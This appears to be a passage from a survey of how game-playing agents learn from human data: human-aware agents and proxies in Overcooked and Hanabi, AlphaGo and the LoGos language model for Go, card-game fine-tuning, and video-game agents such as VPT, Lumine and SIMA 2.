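Researchers had already disagreed about whether an agent needs human data to cooperate with people. They studied the question in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a shared kitchen.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah, Ho and their co-authors built a simple model that imitated human play and trained agents to cooperate with it. They compared these human-aware agents with others trained by self-play or in a population of agents, pairing each with the human model and then with real people. The agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but significantly worse than the human-aware agents when paired with the human model. That test favoured the human-aware agents, which had trained for this kind of partner. The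 pattern also appeared with real people, though less strongly.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse and colleagues, 2021) tried to replace costly human data with a variety of training partners. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains a group of self-play agents and saves copies of each at several stages of training. It then trains a new agent to play well with all of them, including the less skilled early versions. When paired with unfamiliar agents and with people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, by population training, or with a cloned human partner, and people preferred playing with it.

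These results are compatible. Carroll and colleagues had shown that their human model was better than ordinary self-play and population training, but had not tested a deliberately varied group of partners. Even a varied group can leave out things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Its training partners all sought the highest reward, so none behaved like this person.

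Designing an agent to cope with many different conventions can help it cooperate with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such agent, CoMeDi, with people in one kitchen layout. CoMeDi was the only agent whose average score with people exceeded 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner. The evidence is modest (p = 0.045).

Adapting to a stranger is also easier in Overcooked, because both players can see the whole kitchen. A Hanabi player may discover a misunderstanding only after losing a life or an irreplaceable card.

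### Building stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built human proxies, agents that play like people and can serve as test partners. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live and used them to train two proxies for each number of players.

Their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge keeps the proxies and most of the games hidden. Entrants receive 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, about 2% of the collection, so they have to use human data efficiently. They must register their experiment in advance and then get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies for each number of players. An optional second test measures how well an agent predicts people's moves in unseen games.

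The proxies began as clones. During training, Dizdarević and colleagues randomly swapped the colours in each batch of games. This added variety without new records because the rules treat all colours alike. The clones were still brittle. The two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of self-play games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%.

A second stage of training used self-play with a human anchor, as in Diplomacy. It minimises

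L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_RL(θ) + λ · D_KL(π_clone ‖ π_θ)

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, and the second term is the KL divergence between the clone's policy and the new one. For the proxies, λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the clone gives a hint with probability 0.9 and discards with probability 0.1. A new policy that makes the two equally likely has a divergence of 0.37, which adds 0.07 to the loss. One that reverses the probabilities has a divergence of 1.76, which adds 0.35.

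This is the reverse of the KL divergence used in Diplomacy. It heavily penalises a policy for dropping a move that the clone often makes, but allows the policy to adopt a move that the clone almost never makes. After this stage, each proxy lost all its lives in fewer than 0.4% of self-play games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21.

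Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a series of two-player agents that differed only in λ.

| λ | Human moves predicted correctly | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Zero-score games out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

Without an anchor, the agent scored higher than its clone in self-play but coordinated badly with it. With a very strong anchor, it predicted people's moves almost as well as the clone did but kept some of the clone's brittleness. The agent played best with an anchor of intermediate strength, though its play was slightly less humanlike.

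### Three checks on the proxies

The clones scored much higher with the proxies than with copies of themselves, which suggests that the second stage did not replace human conventions with private ones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. An agent that started from the same clone but trained without an anchor improved only from 3.99 to 6.93 when it played with the proxies.

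A second test measured how well the proxies predicted moves in human games that neither they nor the clones had trained on. In two-player games, the clones predicted 67% of moves correctly and the proxies 63%. In three-player games, the figures were 51% for the clones and 44% for the proxies, so the proxies lost more of the human style where the clones had needed the most improvement.

Dizdarević and colleagues also compared how much players knew, on average, about the cards they played, and how often they gave a hint when they could. Both averages were nearly the same for proxies and people. In two-player games, for example, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the two proxies on 45% and 48%. This is weak evidence of shared conventions, since two agents could hint equally often but mean different things by their hints.

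A move-by-move review of one game reveals more, though it covers only 66 turns. The proxies followed H-Group conventions on 88% of those turns. Some of their mistakes looked human, such as confusing one convention with another, but they also failed three times to play a blue 3 that a hint had marked as playable.

### What the released games were worth

The challenge began with a broad set of baselines. Two of those that used no human data were designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. Other-Play stops agents from depending on distinctions that the rules don't make, such as which colour is which. Off-Belief Learning trains agents in levels. The first-level agent interprets past moves as if a player had chosen them at random, so it reads hints almost literally. Each later agent interprets moves as if the agent from the level before had made them.

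Carroll and colleagues used the "best response to a clone" approach in Overcooked. "Anchored self-play" uses the proxies' training method on the small released set of games.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Released set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
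| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Anchored self-play | Released set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play (IPPO) | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Cloning | Released set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *For reference:* best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| *For reference:* proxies with themselves | Full collection | 22.76 | 20.86 |

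These are average scores from games with the proxies. In the two-player game, the best method used no human records, and Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot make good use of a small human dataset. They report no three-player result for Off-Belief Learning because they had no trained agent for that version.

The released games did greatly help one method, best response to a clone. It used the same network design and reinforcement learning settings as plain self-play, so comparing the two nearly isolates the value of the records. Adding a partner cloned from the released games raised the average score by about 9 points with two players and 5.5 with three. Training with a clone of the full collection raised it further and beat Off-Belief Learning. That last result somewhat overstates the method's strength, because the agent practised with a clone trained on the same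 games that had produced its test partners.

Predicting people's moves and cooperating with them were very different skills. The clone trained on the released games predicted human moves better than any other entrant but scored only 2.12 with the two-player proxies. The agent trained as a best response to a clone was among the worst at prediction but came second in play.

In Hanabi, Fictitious Co-Play did not repeat its success in Overcooked, even with 144 training partners (four saved versions of each of 36 agents). Dizdarević and colleagues had the resources for only one training run, so the method might do better with a larger or more varied set of partners.

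DeepSeek-R1, a general language model, had no special training for Hanabi. Describing the H-Group conventions in its prompt raised its average two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91, but it scored zero in at least half of its games with or without them. It ranked first among the three-player entrants, but it played only 100 games instead of 1,000, so its small lead over anchored self-play could easily be chance. The published prompt also mistakenly gives the team three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives, which may have lowered its scores.

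Off-Belief Learning did well with human-like partners it had never seen, likely in part because its later levels arrive at the most common human convention by themselves. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied cards played immediately after being hinted by colour. These plays are risky if the hint is taken literally, but the convention gap was about 40 points for both people and level-5 agents. Both treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable.

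### Conventions from written rules

Later work on Hanabi has relied less on human games. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on expert games in a text version of Hanabi, then used it to help a reinforcement learning agent learn from fewer games. Chirra and colleagues instead had language models write programs that play the game. Each model had two hours to write a program, test it in self-play and revise it. The finished program played without the model.

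These programs averaged up to 21.93 points in two-player self-play. According to Chirra and colleagues, an earlier language-model agent in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reached 17.5 under more generous scoring, which let teams keep their points after losing all their lives.

In some runs, the models also received the written H-Group conventions. Chirra and colleagues then built a hybrid by training a neural network in self-play and penalizing it for departing from the program's moves. The program served as an anchor, as a clone does, but it came from written rules instead of recorded games.

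| Two-player agent | With copies of itself | With the challenge's proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, with H-Group conventions | 21.81 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The hybrid did best with both kinds of partner, although it trained on no human games. It still depended on human knowledge, because players had developed and written down the conventions. The models had also already learned much of the H-Group system, earning 83% to 89% of the points on a test of its rules.

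Chirra and colleagues ran these games themselves, and the scores are not directly comparable with the original baselines. In these tests, the proxies averaged 23.80 with each other, about a point higher than in the original paper, while Off-Belief Learning scored more than a point lower with the proxies.

The results with Will-Hanabi cast doubt on how much a good score with the proxies means. Off-Belief Learning and Fable's first program did about equally well with the proxies, but Fable's program scored nearly three times as much as Off-Belief Learning with Will-Hanabi. The proxies may handle unfamiliar partners better because they take the whole history of a game into account, including signs that a partner is following different conventions, whereas a rule-based program may keep interpreting every hint by its own conventions. Human players probably vary between these extremes.

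### How far a proxy can replace a person

All the recorded games follow H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this leaves plenty of variety, because H-Group is a collection of techniques that players combine differently depending on their skill. But the players have still all learned the same system. Fukushima and Puphal found a convention gap of 22 points even among pairs who were nearly strangers, compared with about 27 for pairs who had played at least five games together. An agent that suits these players may confuse people who have never learned H-Group conventions.

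The records also leave out the worst games. The full collection has no game with a score of zero, and the lowest score in the released set is 13. In the less selective hanab.live sample used by Fukushima and colleagues, the average was 18.5, compared with about 23 in the challenge's data. The proxies therefore had few examples from which to learn how people play when a game is going badly.

Cloning can also lose rare conventions. In a "finesse", a player hints about one card to get another player to play a different, unhinted card. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays in human games that fit this pattern. Based on the literal hints alone, 70% should have failed, but only 6% did. A clone trained on 1,700 of the released games handled common colour hints well, but its convention gap after a colour hint about a different card was −6 points, compared with +61 for people. It also played newly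 drawn, unhinted cards at the wrong moments, and 95.5% of those plays failed.

The choice of partner makes this test hard to interpret. The clone was too weak to finish a game with a copy of itself, so Fukushima and Puphal paired it with a level-5 Off-Belief Learning agent, which hardly ever uses finesses. A clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would also fail if it mistook its partner's move for one. Fukushima and Puphal note that a clone of the level-5 agent did much better with the same partner, but that clone had learned its partner's conventions. They did not test the challenge's proxies, which learned from far more games and may have kept more of the rare conventions.

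People also learn about a partner from one game to the next. The proxies can respond to events within a game, but their policies stay fixed between games, so the challenge cannot test whether a person and an agent would adapt to each other over repeated games.

Dizdarević and colleagues did not test the proxies with people, which they call the "ultimate validation". The closest evidence comes from an earlier experiment in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which compared two agents with human experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. One agent had trained as a best response to a clone, and the other, piKL3, combined learning and search with a human anchor. The agents and experts all played with a range of people they had not practised with. Random usernames and artificial pauses hid which players were agents.

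Overall, both agents scored higher as partners than the experts did, so methods based on cloned play can work with real people. The agents tended to do better with non-experts, while experts did clearly better with other experts, but each group had few games and the standard errors were large. The experts were also playing under unfamiliar conditions, since many advanced players prefer other versions of Hanabi and regular partners they can discuss strategy with after each game.

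## Go: human games relabelled by a stronger program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins. Go has no partners or hidden information, so a good move doesn't depend on shared conventions the way a Hanabi hint does. A strong program can judge moves in any position, including those from human games, so developers can keep the human positions and replace the human moves with better ones.

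### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

According to Quanta Magazine (2017), DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes the resulting program, which looks ahead with a search that uses one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

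AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random play. Its single network gives a probability p(a) for each move and a prediction v of the result. Before each move, a search explores likely continuations and produces better probabilities, π(a). Once the game ends with result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training reduces

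(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The second term is the behaviour cloning loss, with the program's own search as the teacher instead of a person. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search then gives the network better moves to copy.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the score doesn't prove that human games had held AlphaGo back. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

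DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. It predicted people's moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting training. Self-play therefore beat pure imitation, but this result doesn't show that starting from human games does harm. AlphaGo Master provides a closer test because it combined AlphaGo Zero's algorithm with human data and handcrafted features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11.

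### Why a language model returned to human games

AlphaGo Zero chooses moves but cannot explain them. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LoGos, a general language model meant to discuss a position, choose a good move and still solve mathematics and coding problems.

When Ma and colleagues applied reinforcement learning alone to Qwen and DeepSeek models with no special training in Go, none reached the level of a program that imitates beginners. Reinforcement learning is also slow for a language model, because the model may write thousands of tokens before each move. People have recorded millions of Go games but little of the reasoning behind the moves.

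Ma and colleagues collected more than 5 million games by professionals and top amateurs and sampled over 10 million positions from them, about two per game. They ran every position through KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go through self-play. For each position, KataGo listed up to ten candidate moves, each with a likely continuation and an estimated win rate.

Software turned this output into text with a fixed structure. The text states whose turn it is, goes through several candidate moves, compares them and gives an answer. In one example, White can play at C10, D10 or C9, with win rates of 52.4%, 51.8% and 51.5%, so the answer is C10. A template generated the reasons, whereas experts wrote them for the annotated Werewolf games.

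The training label is the move KataGo chooses, whatever the person played next. By contrast, Metamon's critic could only reduce the influence of weak human moves in Pokémon. Here a program corrects people, the reverse of the kart experiment in the background section.

Another 100,000 examples pair a position with a comment from a game analysis by a professional or top amateur. In one comment, the analyst suggests that Black could jump to the "star point" (a marked point on the board) at the bottom centre. Ma and colleagues removed greetings and announcements of winners, then mixed all the Go data with long worked solutions in mathematics, coding and other subjects.

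| What LoGos learned from | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Realistic positions | Strong human players |
| Go vocabulary and commentary | Human commentators |
| Best moves, continuations and win rates | KataGo |
| Long worked reasoning in other subjects | Mostly other language models |

The team fine-tuned the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on this mixture. Both then played at roughly beginner level.

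### Grading answers against one another

For the second stage, Ma and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. LoGos analyses a recorded position, names a move and predicts its win rate. The reward depends on where KataGo ranks the move:

| KataGo's rank for the move | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.1·f(e) |
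| 2 or 3 | 0.8 − 0.1·f(e) − 0.2·f(g) |
| 4 to 10 | 0.6 − 0.1·f(e) − 0.2·f(g) |
| Outside the top ten, correct format | 0.1 |
| Wrong format | 0 |

Here e is the error in the predicted win rate, g is how far the move's win rate falls below that of the best move, and f(x) = 10x / (1 + 10x). The function f rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1, so even a very poor prediction carries a penalty of less than 0.1.

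GRPO then turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Ma and colleagues sampled 16 answers per position, but this example uses four for simplicity. Suppose KataGo's best move has a win rate of 52%.

| Answer | KataGo's rank | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate | Reward | Advantage |
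|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 52% | 52% | 1.00 | +1.31 |
| B | 3 | 49.5% | 59.5% | 0.71 | +0.44 |
| C | 7 | 42% | 52% | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| D | Outside the top ten | – | – | 0.10 | −1.40 |

The mean reward is 0.565 and the standard deviation is 0.332. Training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. If the other three answers had all been as bad as D, C would have had an advantage of +1.73, so training can make the same move more or less likely depending on what else the model tried. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that position.

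The advantage applies to every token in an answer, so training also reinforces a false statement about the board if it comes before a good move. GRPO limits how much one update can change the model and adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Ma and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of only 0.0005, so it constrains the model much less than the anchors used in Hanabi.

Giving partial credit produced stronger models than rewarding only the best move or rewarding the top three equally. Removing the finer adjustments for win rates made no significant difference.

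### How well LoGos plays

Ma and colleagues tested LoGos on 1,000 positions from games by players of various skill levels. They compared it with general models and with KataGo-HumanSL, a program trained on human games to imitate players of a chosen rank.

| Model | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| HumanSL, beginner (18 kyu) | 67.4% |
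| HumanSL, 1 dan | 79.7% |
| HumanSL, top amateur or professional (9 dan) | 87.8% |
| LoGos, 7 billion parameters | 88.1% |
| LoGos, 32 billion parameters | 88.6% |

A move counts as correct if it is any of KataGo's candidates, not just the best one, which helps explain why even imitation beginners score 67.4%. The general models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table does not show how current models would do.

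The smaller LoGos model beats the strongest HumanSL setting by only three positions out of 1,000, and the larger one by eight. Each score has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so these differences could easily be chance. The test also favours LoGos because KataGo supplied both the correct answers and the reward used in training. HumanSL was trained to match human moves, including those that differ from KataGo's. If KataGo misjudges a position, LoGos gets credit for repeating the mistake. Endgame puzzles with exact solutions would provide a more independent test. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) used such puzzles to compare KataGo with perfect play.

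Full games are better evidence of strength. Ma and colleagues had LoGos play general models, HumanSL at 1 kyu and 9 dan, and Golaxy, a program they rate as equal to a mid-level professional. They conclude that LoGos is comparable to professional players. In a separate tournament among several models, Elo ratings correlated with scores on the 1,000 positions (r = 0.92). But a test that separates beginners from experts can produce a high correlation even if it ranks the experts poorly.

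HumanSL's ranks are also only approximate. Hsueh and Ikeda found in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* that its strength depends on how it selects moves from its probabilities. It matched the intended strength less well when it always played the most probable move, or sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, than when it used a setting between the two.

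In one game against Golaxy, LoGos was well ahead for the first 160 moves, then made several mistakes and lost its lead within the next 40. It repeatedly played near the opponent's last move when a more important point was available elsewhere. LoGos received each game as a list of moves, so it had to work out where all the stones were, which became harder as the list grew. When Ma and colleagues added a grid of the current board and repeated the training, accuracy stayed high beyond 200 moves. The grid presented the same game in a more useful form and added no human knowledge.

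LoGos may also have had too little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Even its reinforcement learning used positions from the human games, with one move per position, so it never had to play on from a position it had reached itself.

Learning Go did little harm to the model's other abilities. The larger LoGos beat the standard Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size on all six general tests. The smaller one beat its counterpart on five and lost on a set of difficult science questions, 37.9% to 39.9%. These gains probably came from the worked solutions in other subjects. In a comparison that kept those solutions fixed, adding 10 million Go examples lowered the score on competition mathematics from 73.2% to 72.9% and on the science questions from 61.9% to 60.6%.

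### Good moves, unreliable explanations

Amateur players reviewed 226 of LoGos's answers. They judged 218 of the moves correct but only 125 of the explanations. They marked 61 explanations as ambiguous and 40 as wrong, and 37 of the wrong ones accompanied a correct move. In one case, LoGos chose a good move at D17 but called it a star point, when the star point is one point away at D16. The reinforcement learning reward did not depend on whether LoGos used Go terms correctly.

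Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested one term, "atari", more systematically in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*. Atari is a move that leaves an opposing group with only one adjacent empty point, so the player can capture it next turn. They made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of a single stone, so that a certain move was atari in one position but not the other. After further fine-tuning on Go terms, win rates and commentary, the smaller LoGos judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1%, it called the move atari in both positions.

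The mistakes were also linked to poor judgments of moves. In the positions where the move was not atari, playing it reduced the average win rate to about 5%, compared with 49% for a better move. When the model wrongly called the move atari, it clearly preferred one of the two moves in only about one in nine cases, but in 91% of those it chose the bad one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the wrong label caused the bad choice, and their extra fine-tuning may have introduced some of the errors.

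### The missing test of the human contribution

None of LoGos's published experiments isolates what people contributed. The models trained without the first stage lacked both the human commentary and KataGo's analysis. In another experiment, a model that learned in the first stage to name the best move without going through the candidates stayed below 50% after reinforcement learning, compared with 88% for the full method. This shows the value of writing out the analysis, but KataGo and a template produced that analysis.

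A useful further experiment would remove the commentary and ask players to judge the explanations again. Another would replace the human positions with positions from KataGo's self-play, then compare the models on games between people. Human positions could be useful because they contain mistakes and styles of play that a strong program rarely produces, but nobody has measured whether they help LoGos.

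Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a scalable source of expert knowledge like KataGo. Such a source would be hard to find for games that depend on conventions, such as Werewolf and Hanabi.

### Eight card games, mostly without human players

Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, also fine-tuned language models on expert play, but programs produced the records for seven of their eight card games: DouDizhu, GuanDan, Uno, Gin Rummy and three forms of poker. For the eighth, Riichi Mahjong, they used records of human experts on the Japanese site Tenhou because the strongest Mahjong programs are not public.

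They trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give an action without explaining it. This worked much better than it had in Go, perhaps because each prompt listed the legal actions and described the current state of the game. After training on all eight games, the models won 85% to 88% of their DouDizhu games against a rule-based program, compared with 34.5% for the best general model without this training. In Mahjong, models trained only on the human games scored 1.33 to 1.44 against the strong program Mortal, where 1.5 would be an equal share. Each played only 50 games, so the results are compatible with equal strength but do not establish it.

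Wang and colleagues kept only the winners' moves in the training data. In DouDizhu, one player, the landlord, faces two farmers who win or lose together, so this rule also keeps the mistakes of a farmer whose partner won the game. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why some models played badly as the farmers. It can't be the only reason, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data won 78% of its games as the farmers, while a 14-billion-parameter one won only 57%.

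Unlike LoGos, these models were first trained only on games, and their general abilities fell. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of them again on 60,000 examples of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, plus 8,000 from the games.

| Model and test | Before game training | After game training | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, knowledge | 48.0% | 44.7% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 46.6% | 35.2% | 47.2% |
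| Llama 3.1, coding | 70.7% | 61.0% | 65.2% |
| GLM-4, knowledge | 48.0% | 35.1% | 31.8% |
| GLM-4, mathematics | 52.4% | 37.2% | 41.0% |
| GLM-4, coding | 76.2% | 39.6% | 68.9% |

The extra training restored Llama's mathematics score and much of GLM's coding score, with little overall effect on play, but GLM's knowledge score fell further. Both models also became worse at following instructions, which the added data did not specifically cover. Llama's instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 69.0% during the general training, and GLM's fell from 63.4% to 56.0%.

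## Video games: learning from screen, keyboard and mouse recordings

A Go record lists every move, but a video of someone playing a video game rarely shows which keys the player pressed or how far they moved the mouse. Behaviour cloning needs those actions, so it cannot directly use most of the gameplay videos online. Developers can either infer the missing actions or pay people to play while software logs their inputs.

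### Inferring actions from video

OpenAI took the first route with Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials to make tools and buildings. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play while software logged their keyboard and mouse inputs. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers actions from video, then used the model to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of video from the web.

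Inferring an action afterwards is easier than predicting it in advance. When a player stands in front of a closed chest, the earlier frames don't show whether the player will open it, walk past or turn around. If the next frame shows the chest's contents, the player must have opened it. The labelling model estimates the action aₜ from the whole clip, frames o₁ to o_T, while a policy has only the frames up to that point, o₁ to oₜ. The labelling model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy on contractor recordings kept out of training. It needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a clone trained on the same recordings.

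Searches with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" produced about 270,000 hours of web video, and a filter removed segments with channel logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode. The team then trained a model to imitate the inferred actions in the remaining footage. The model learned to chop down trees and turn the wood into planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training on recordings of contractors building houses, it also made wooden and stone tools.

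Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Each game lasted ten minutes.

| Item obtained | Agent | People with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

An agent that started from a random network earned almost no reward. The successful agent started from a clone fine-tuned on videos of the early game, which also served as its anchor policy. Without the KL penalty, the agent got no further than the first few items, probably because it forgot later skills while practising the early ones. This stage took about 14 billion frames, or about 194,000 hours of the agent's own play at 20 frames a second. That is nearly three times the amount of human video.

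The labelling model may not have needed so many contractor recordings. In a smaller experiment, training it on more than about 100 hours of recordings did not improve the clones trained on its labels.

### How Lumine learned from recorded play

ByteDance logged players' inputs directly for *Lumine* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained an agent on Genshin Impact, an adventure game set in a large open world. Seventy paid players recorded 2,424 hours of play between March and May 2025. They started with new accounts and played through the first region, Mondstadt, which took about 30 hours each time. They had to keep the default keys, use only four characters that the game provides and avoid needless camera movements. These rules made the recordings more consistent but less varied than ordinary play.

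Lumine started as Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. It then went through three stages of training, all on material from the same recordings.

| Stage | Human play | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,731 hours | The player's actions |
| Instruction following | 200 hours | Actions that fit a written instruction |
| Reasoning | 15 hours | Occasional written thoughts, and actions that fit them |

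For pre-training, the team removed 95% of the moments when players did nothing, along with clips with shaky camera movement. The team also mixed in general web data so the model would keep its other abilities.

The instructions came from a labelling method much like OpenAI's. People sorted 165 hours of play into 38 kinds of activity, such as fighting or collecting. A small model trained on these labels reached about 83% accuracy and then labelled all the raw recordings. Wherever the label changed, GPT-4.1 wrote instructions for the surrounding four seconds. The team chose these moments because the pre-trained model tended to continue whatever it was doing.

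For the reasoning stage, experienced players watched recordings of the first hour of the story and wrote about 15,000 thoughts in the first person. A typical thought covers what just happened, what matters now and what to do next. Unlike the Werewolf experts, who wrote down their reasons during play, these annotators inferred a player's thinking from the video. Their explanations may therefore not match what the player had in mind.

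### Actions written as text

Lumine receives a new image five times a second and writes the next 200 milliseconds of keyboard and mouse input as a short line of text. The line starts with three numbers for mouse movement and scrolling, followed by six groups of keys that each cover 33 milliseconds. In one example, the agent runs to a treasure chest and opens it.

| Text | Effect |
|---|---|
| 92 0 0 | Turns the view to the right, without vertical movement or scrolling |
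| Shift W, three times | Dashes forward for about 100 milliseconds |
| F W, twice | Releases Shift, keeps moving and presses F to open the chest |
| F | Stops moving and keeps F pressed |

A key stays down if the next group repeats it and is released otherwise. Because the actions are ordinary text, the developers did not have to change the model's structure or its training loss. Each key takes a single token, which keeps the line short enough to write in real time.

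The first token of each reply determines whether the model writes a thought or outputs keys immediately. Writing a thought increases the time until the first group of keys is ready from about 114 milliseconds to about 234, so the character briefly stands idle. During the first act of the story, the full agent wrote 593 thoughts, of which Tan and colleagues judged 8.8% to be wrong. The most common error was describing something that was not on the screen.

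### What each stage added

The team tested short tasks in four categories: collecting, combat, talking to characters and puzzles. After the instruction stage, a version of Lumine given only the current image completed more than 80% of the simple tasks in every category. General models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse, even though the testers paused the game while these models generated their responses. Precise instructions also helped. Lumine collected iron ore in two of five attempts when told only to collect it, but in all five when told to hit the ore and pick up the pieces.

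During pre-training, the model learned to pick up nearby objects within 100 hours of data and to fight reliably after about 1,000. It learned to find its way around last, after more than 1,800 hours according to the paper, although the filtered dataset has only 1,731. Skipping pre-training made the agent worse overall but slightly better at talking to characters, because the recordings often show players walking past them.

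To test longer play, the team divided the first act into five parts and ran each part three times.

| Successful runs out of 15 | Current image only | Up to 20 recent images and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning stage | 1 | 10 |
| With reasoning stage | 8 | 14 |

Both additions helped, but the columns differ in the amount of pre-training as well as in memory. The versions with recent images were trained for three passes through the pre-training data, and the others for only one because additional passes did not improve them.

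The full agent finished the act in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 53 minutes for expert players and 78 for new players. The players whose recordings it learned from were also fast, because the team had rejected candidates who could not finish the act within an hour.

Gaps in the 15 hours of reasoning data affected the agent's play. It rarely healed its characters or used fast travel, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the lack of such examples in the first hour of the story. Its memory of 20 images also covered only four seconds, so it would start a detour around a wall, lose the context for it and walk back to the wall.

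### Games Lumine had not seen

| Game and section | In the training data? | Lumine | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genshin Impact, acts II and III | Yes, but without written thoughts | 4.7 hours | 3.6 hours (experts) |
| Wuthering Waves, first two missions | No | 107 minutes | 101 minutes (new players) |
| Honkai: Star Rail, first chapter | No | 7 hours | 4.7 hours (new players) |

The averages for new players in the last two games come from only five people, whose styles varied widely. Wuthering Waves also has controls and combat very similar to Genshin Impact's, so the behavior Lumine had already learned mostly worked there.

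Lumine did less well in Honkai: Star Rail, where characters take turns in combat and cannot jump. It kept trying to jump across gaps. In fights, it sometimes pressed the right keys by chance, partly because the game shares some keys with the one Lumine learned from. It beat the final boss only after lowering the difficulty. In Black Myth: Wukong, a harder game with realistic graphics, it could move and fight but could not complete longer tasks. Lumine's skills clearly transfer to other games, but the evidence is strongest for games that resemble the one it learned from.

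### SIMA 2 and Game-TARS

Two other agents from late 2025 learned from a wider range of games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) fine-tuned a Gemini model mostly on human play. Some players described their recordings afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one giving live instructions while the other played, so each instruction came before the action it explained. Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue to a small selection of the recordings.

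SIMA 2 then practised in its training games, earning rewards for completing tasks, most of which came from people. Its success rate was roughly double that of SIMA 1. Gemini Pro without this training completed only 7.0% of the automatically scored tasks. The training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by about 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test.

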